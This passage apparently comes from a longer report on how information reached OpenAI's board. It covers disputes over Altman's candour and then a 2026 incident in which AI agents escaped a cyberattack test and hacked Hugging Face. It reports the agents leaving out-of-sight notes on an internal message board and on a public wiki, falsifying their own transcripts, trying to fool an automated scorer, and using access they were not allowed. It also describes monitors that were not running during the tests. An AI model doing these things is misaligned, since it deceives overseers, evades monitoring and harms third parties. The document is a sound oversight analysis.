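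| Around the end of 2022 | Microsoft had released a model in India without the required review | One named recollection, plus journalists' accounts |
| Until 2023 | Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | A named recollection, with the ownership confirmed by OpenAI |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned about it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Her testimony alone might therefore carry little weight, but McCauley also testified about the launch, according to TechCrunch's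 *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026).

OpenAI's side has replied that the launch did not look important. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, wrote that ChatGPT was a research project and that its underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. Some employees had reportedly bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. If Altman also expected few users, he could reasonably have thought that telling the directors would not change what they did. The directors could have avoided the disagreement by deciding in advance which releases they wanted to hear about.

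The account of the GPT-4 features is harder to explain innocently. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book, which drew on insiders' accounts. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) reports a similar version from Ronan Farrow, who investigated OpenAI for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. In his version, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The two accounts may share a source, so they do not necessarily confirm each other. Altman may also have misremembered or confused a discussion with an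 approval.

Toner could check this claim because an approval should leave a record and she knew which records to ask for. The directors had no such opportunity with the release in India. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee, whom the passage does not name, asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch describes the model as GPT-4 and lists the release among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

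Altman may have regarded the release in India as Microsoft's lapse, although the panel belonged to both companies. Like the overseer in Ronald Dye's model, the directors had no reason to ask about a release they had never heard of. A list of every deployment, with the date of its safety review, would have shown the gap. The board instead learned of it because an employee happened to stop a director on the way out.

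Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, although he constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Nobody disputes that he had owned the fund, but if OpenAI is right, he had little to gain from hiding it.

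The fund was not directly related to safety, but directors need to know an executive's interests to judge how far to trust his reports. They also learned late that Altman, before he became chief executive, had made a pact with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both asked him to. Zvi quotes The New Yorker as reporting that all three men confirmed the pact, that Brockman called it informal, and that the board was alarmed to learn of it. Altman disputed the magazine's description of it as a deal for the job.

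Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. The number of cases persuaded her and the other three directors. If each of the four gaps were twice as likely under a chief executive who misleads the board as under a careless one, and the gaps were independent, together they would raise the probability of deliberate misleading from 50% to about 94%.

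The cases were probably not independent, because a single habit, such as not thinking to inform the board, could explain several of them. The directors also chose their examples after they had stopped trusting Altman, drawing on years of briefings they had mostly not checked. The examples are much better evidence that the board could not rely on what it heard than of the reason why.

According to McCauley's testimony, the board was hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun copying dishonest behaviour. If that was true, reports may have been unreliable before they reached Altman, and replacing him would not have made all of them reliable.

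### Mira Murati and GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented episode involves Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, when OpenAI was preparing its GPT-4 Turbo model. In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

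Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel anyway.

This is sworn, first-hand evidence that the two accounts differed and that Murati disbelieved Altman's. It does not rule out a misunderstanding, since Kwon might have given a qualified answer that Altman shortened to a yes. Kwon would be the best witness on that point.

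At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a more damaging version, in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer, who had to assume that Molo's description was accurate, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati's account is right, the panel did review the model, and Schizer's criticism applies only to the false assurance.

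Murati discovered the discrepancy because she could ask the lawyer, Kwon, directly. An outside director told by Altman that "legal has cleared it" would have needed a reason to doubt him and a way to reach Kwon without going through him. Requiring a signed note from the general counsel for every exemption would have let directors check the claim.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever described the Turbo episode to the directors in a memo. He testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left for unrelated reasons. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

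Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he wanted the directors to know about this behaviour and thought they should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages covers material on both men.

He sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". The memo survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit. Lawyers also have copies of the memo about Brockman.

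Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. As a top executive, she had seen a good deal first-hand, but some of what she passed on was hearsay. For example, the memo alleged that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, had told this to Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Altman and Y Combinator's co-founder, Paul Graham, have both publicly denied that the firm fired him, although The New Yorker reported that Graham had said otherwise in private, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*.

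Sutskever did not check the Turbo story either. The memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", but he had not asked Jason Kwon for his opinion. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said "it didn't occur to me". Two years later he still did not know whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known Altman's position on a review. He told the lawyer that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

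The memo let the directors get information without going through Altman, but they now depended on Murati, who supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever, who arranged them into a case against Altman. If Murati supplied nearly all of the evidence, her mistakes would affect the whole memo, even though its 52 pages could suggest a lot of independent evidence. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to particular people, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. The secrecy made checking harder, because any question to Kwon or Lightcap might have got back to Altman.

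Even so, allegations against Altman reported through management in the ordinary way would have had to pass through Altman himself. The independent directors had the authority to order an inquiry without telling him in advance, and the memo gave them ample reason to do so.

Sutskever has interests that could bias him for or against OpenAI. He left in 2024 and announced a competing company, but his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Murati also runs a competitor now.

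### The dismissal

Murati testified that Altman sometimes deceived her and others and created "chaos", but that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification for dismissing him. She said her criticism was "completely management related". After the dismissal, she feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She told The New Yorker that she had shared what she saw with the board and stood by it. Reporting a problem is consistent with opposing the remedy, but it is awkward that the main source of the board's evidence did not accept its case for dismissal.

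The directors said little in public, perhaps partly because explaining their evidence would have revealed that the screenshots came from Murati, whom they had briefly made chief executive in Altman's place. Without an explanation, employees and investors had to decide whether to trust four directors, most of whom they rarely saw, or a chief executive they knew. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned.

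Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that some trial testimony blamed bad legal advice instead, but that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Toner's own position on the board had also been in question. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. Sutskever testified that he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that at one point he supported removing her. Her colleagues may therefore have had genuine objections to her, regardless of what Altman told them.

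### The WilmerHale review

The directors who resigned had demanded an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct. On 8 December 2023 a special committee led by Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

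OpenAI's published summary is partly critical of the old board, which acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The summary also contains findings less favourable to Altman than the new board's "full confidence" in him might suggest. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately recounted the reasons for its decision. It also found that the directors acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

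Much of the later argument was about WilmerHale's conclusion that the decision to fire Altman arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor and Summers cited this conclusion in reply to Toner and McCauley, and wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that, in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

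The finding explains why the directors acted but does not establish whether Altman had told them the truth about the GPT-4 features or the release in India. A director can believe that every current product is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who gives wrong information about safety reviews. Toner complained that inaccurate reports had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the safety processes were working. In another example of uncertainty absorption, the published summary does not discuss any of the individual episodes, so readers cannot tell what WilmerHale concluded about them.

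People disagree about how broad the review was. OpenAI said WilmerHale had evaluated the management and governance issues raised with the old board, and others the firm found itself. The commentator Zvi summarises The New Yorker's reporting as describing a narrow search for possible crimes, one that would let the company return to normal, and he calls the investigation "mostly fake". An anonymous person close to the review told the magazine that it had not found Altman to be a "George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to a legend about Washington's honesty as a boy. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but was too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

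WilmerHale reportedly gave its findings only in oral briefings. OpenAI published no written report, and in its own summary it said the firm had "briefed" the special committee several times. Not writing a report can have good reasons. Witnesses may speak more freely, and opponents in a lawsuit have no report to demand. But people who were not at the briefings must rely on the memories of those who were.

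The lack of a written report became a problem for the directors who joined later. OpenAI announced three of them the same day as the review's outcome: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors, also anonymous, told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. With a written report, the company could have settled the matter by checking who had received a copy, and could have given one to any director who had not.

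Written records can also be disputed. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time reviewed by The New Yorker, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remembered him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. If the notes are right, anyone who later relied on the minutes would not have known that a director had voted against the deal.

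The review also had little value as evidence in court. Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude it, arguing in part that OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 25 March 2026, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not to tell the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. Gonzalez Rogers also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. She wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" about the investigation and made no finding on its quality.

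Along with the review, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It later gave its Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, the power to delay releases. With a hotline, an employee who knew about something like the release in India could report it without having to meet a director by chance. But OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who would read the messages. If only managers read them, a complaint about the chief executive would go to people who work for him.

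### What the verdict left undecided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI in Elon Musk's suit against the company. The jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Its role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

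The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether anyone had enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. They did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk should lose because of his own misconduct in trying to hire away its staff for a competing business.

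Even a verdict on those questions might not have settled whether Altman misled his directors. Musk's claims were about what OpenAI had done with a charity, so jurors could have found for either side whether or not they believed Altman about the board. Musk's lawyers used the evidence about candour mainly to attack Altman as a witness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner for this purpose. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and pass that control to his children. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

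## Warnings before and after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Separately, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

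### From the first sighting to the technical report

The models worked as agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents in these tests were supposed to work alone, but they began using an internal OpenAI service as a message board to leave each other notes. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How far the information went |
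|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team. OpenAI did not say whom it told |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found an administrator-level break-in and rebuilt it | The leaders handling the incident, who did not know about the message board |
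| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI did not say who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, but OpenAI did not |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | The public knew of the attack but not its source |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI's executives and Hugging Face |
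| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public |

Accounts of the first contact between the companies differ. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI says it first messaged Hugging Face on 17 July. Both could be right if that message was a routine customer enquiry that Wolf did not count. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were.

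It is less clear when OpenAI first told a government. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to one of Reuters' sources. A California official later said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law, according to Mission Local. On 31 August OpenAI replied to written questions from members of Congress, including one about whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the reply did not name any such agency.

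### Signals that did not reach the leaders

On 5 July, the leaders handling the incident lacked information that at least two groups of colleagues had. One group had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff had traced an alert to it on 27 June. OpenAI has not explained why neither observation reached those leaders. The message board began in training runs, while the June alert concerned a cybersecurity test, so different teams may have been responsible. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

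Staff may also have become used to this kind of behaviour, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings, so the late-May team may not have thought its sighting was worth reporting. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", a remark Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted in a letter to Sam Altman. But one remark is weak evidence of what a whole company believed.

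If the on-call staff who judged the 27 June alert had not heard about the earlier internet access, they may have seen only odd activity inside a test designed to encourage hacking. Together, the two observations showed that agents could both share what they learned and reach the internet. As with the Firestone tyres, better routing of information might have helped.

However, poor routing does not fully explain the decision to resume testing. By 5 July the responders had found unauthorised administrator access to an internal service, and they revoked the agents' credentials. The access was a serious warning even without the message board. They blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests started again two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

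### Two employees' emails to executives

In late September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. DT Next republished the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the story, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

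The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, viewed messages setting out the employees' concerns, which makes this better evidence than an anonymous recollection. It did not identify the executives who replied, and its account of their answer may rest partly on what the employees said. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The Times did not say whether Brockman or Stuckey had received the emails.

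OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

The newspaper reported that the executives read the employees' warning, answered it and rejected it, although its headline described the employees as ignored. A clearer rule for telling executives about problems might have brought the late-May sighting to their attention. It would not have helped these two employees, who needed a hearing from someone with authority over the executives.

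OpenAI's later findings support the substance of their warning. The company uses automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, these monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour.

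Acting on the emails might not have prevented the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so extra monitoring of upcoming products might not have covered it. The Times also did not report that the employees had mentioned the message board or the internet access. They seem to have warned about a general weakness, while the late-May team had seen a specific failure. An executive who knew about both would have found it harder to treat the monitoring problem as hypothetical.

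OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI did act on a later warning in September 2026, when it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the company was under public scrutiny and several official investigations, which made it much riskier to reject a warning.

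### When OpenAI's directors learned of the incident

OpenAI has not published the date when directors first heard about the models' behaviour. In its first public statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the board's Safety and Security Committee, so some directors had probably heard by then, a day after the company connected its models to Hugging Face.

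According to the statement, those briefings covered new controls on OpenAI's infrastructure and their impact. The directors could have discussed such controls without learning about the late-May sighting, the alert on 27 June or the employees' emails. Three days later OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. In the technical report it described the committee as providing independent oversight, but did not say what the directors had asked for or decided.

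In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the investigation. He also asked for any recommendations from the committee that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out, and gave the company until 24 September to reply.

The published accounts do not show whether any director knew of the emails before the attack. If the executives did not mention the warning to the committee, the directors had no chance to object to putting the release schedule first.

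The committee can delay a release, but that power was of little use here because nobody planned to release the main model, a research prototype. A list of deployments would have shown directors the release in India but not the prototype. To learn about the prototype, they would also have needed a record of powerful models in internal use and of serious incidents during testing.

### "Could have" and "should have"

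OpenAI admitted on 26 August that it had missed early signs, but its two publications that day differed in wording. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it admitted a mistake, writing that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both quoted the milder "could have". The difference may not have been deliberate, but someone who read only the technical report would have thought OpenAI conceded less than it did.

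The company had found that its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incidents. A security engineer might see a message board as a model-training problem, while a researcher might see it as a curiosity. OpenAI therefore plans to centralise its response and add rules for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan. These will set out:

- which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently;
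- which safety, security and research teams must respond;
- who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

OpenAI has also connected its monitors to an alert system that can page staff at any hour. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop.

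The 30-minute rule still depends on the monitors detecting the problem and on staff taking a pause seriously when alerts are frequent. The published plan covers decisions among staff and managers, but does not specify which incidents the company must report to directors, or how soon. The plan would probably have helped the late-May team more than the two employees, who complained about a decision that executives had already made.

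### Demands for records and answers

On 3 August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records (Bird, 2026). These included records about how the company discovered the attack, earlier intrusions by its models, and staff who knew about them. Another category covered concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for tests, including human monitoring. The two employees' emails seem to fall within that category, although the Times did not report them until eight weeks later.

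The attorneys general warned that courts could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep the records if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that it not punish employees for protected whistleblowing, and that it stop this type of cybersecurity test until it had shown that it could run one responsibly. They required OpenAI only to keep documents, not to hand them over. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

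Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking for answers as well as documents. Three weeks later, OpenAI referred them mainly to its own publications and to outside reports, including those by METR and Redwood Research, which had examined the agents' behaviour. Casar (2026) responded on 2 September, calling the reply insufficient and listing what was missing. OpenAI had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, although it acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote. It also had not confirmed or denied a claim by one of Reuters' sources that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

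A few days later, another incident showed how much OpenAI's answers could leave out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents spent about two months using a little-visited public website to swap tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and that it had refused to answer.

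Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the website for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not address the allegation about executives. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the website but would not say when. The Commission may therefore have known about the incident while members of Congress were still asking about it.

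On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions by 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report and said it was "reckless" not to take stronger action once researchers knew about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

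Whether "reckless" is fair depends on who knew what when the tests resumed. If the person who approved the restart knew about the message board and the internet access, Hawley's charge is strong. If nobody had passed those facts on, the decision looks more like the result of a poor reporting system, though the break-in found on 5 July was still a reason to wait. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* also asked who authorised the restart and who, if anyone, was told about the late-May sighting. It cautioned that Hawley's letter was not a subpoena, and that companies often answer such letters with documents that leave the questions unresolved.

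## OpenAI's outside investigators and dismissed researchers

When members of Congress asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, the company referred them partly to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had limited what the investigators could examine and publish, and they relied on one of OpenAI's models to read most of the evidence. Five weeks after their report came out, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact, along with two of his colleagues.

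### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its methods as well as its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under a contract with METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

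The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part in the attack, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later about 200 more. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell from the transcripts alone how much was missing. To check, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the sender's transcript for only three of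 those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI had earlier chosen to use the smaller set because assembling a fuller one would take a lot of time. After this check, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and traced six more to a likely author. In the fuller set, they also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators had not known this when they wrote their earlier drafts.

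Directors cannot read every test log, but they could use this method by having someone who works for them draw a few entries at random and ask where each one appears in management's reports.

### Scope and redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. The investigators stated on the first page that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers some assurance, because the investigators could have refused to say it, but readers still have to rely on the investigators' judgment of what was important.

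Most of the marked cuts protected intellectual property. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research prototype behind most of the attack, some figures about the transcripts, and part of a method for estimating lost data. The investigators had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. The missing training details matter most, because without them outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's other models might behave the same way.

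The agreed scope excluded much more than the redactions did. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, so they could not establish why early warnings had failed to reach the people who restarted the tests. They also did not cover the following week, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. OpenAI said it had chosen 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That end date is sensible for a study of the attack, but it is too early to show how far OpenAI lost control of its own systems.

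A day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises those requirements, which went well beyond what METR received.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype that made up about 95% of the agents |
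| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for earlier cases | Nothing, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the prototype either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

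### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that nobody should call the report independent when the company under investigation chose the dates, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. The investigators partly conceded the last point. They wrote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but readers don't know which judgment calls were affected and so can't easily allow for the effect.

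Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail or to let outside researchers in. Without them, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts. The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got their test answers. Many people, including Platformer's columnist, had thought the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours.

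About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, and OpenAI allowed the report to include these figures although they were unflattering. The report is good evidence about what the agents did during that week in July, but weak evidence about OpenAI's management, which the investigators had agreed not to examine. A director or regulator would therefore be wrong to treat it as a general review of the incident.

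### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Three people could not read them in six days, so they instructed copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, label suspicious behaviour and write up the best examples. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but had to defer substantially to the model.

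The model made some ordinary mistakes. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were more worried that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

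GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They thought reading about agents colluding might have made the model more likely to collude.

This is uncertainty absorption again, but with a model drawing the conclusions. Checking with a second copy of the model helps less than checking with a second person, since copies probably share the same blind spots, much like managers who all apply the same test. A model from another company would be a better check. The investigators could also add some transcripts with known deception and count how many the model reports.

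The agents had altered some of the evidence before anyone saw it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though more successful forgeries would have been harder to find. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. No agent alerted a human, although a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task.

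### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

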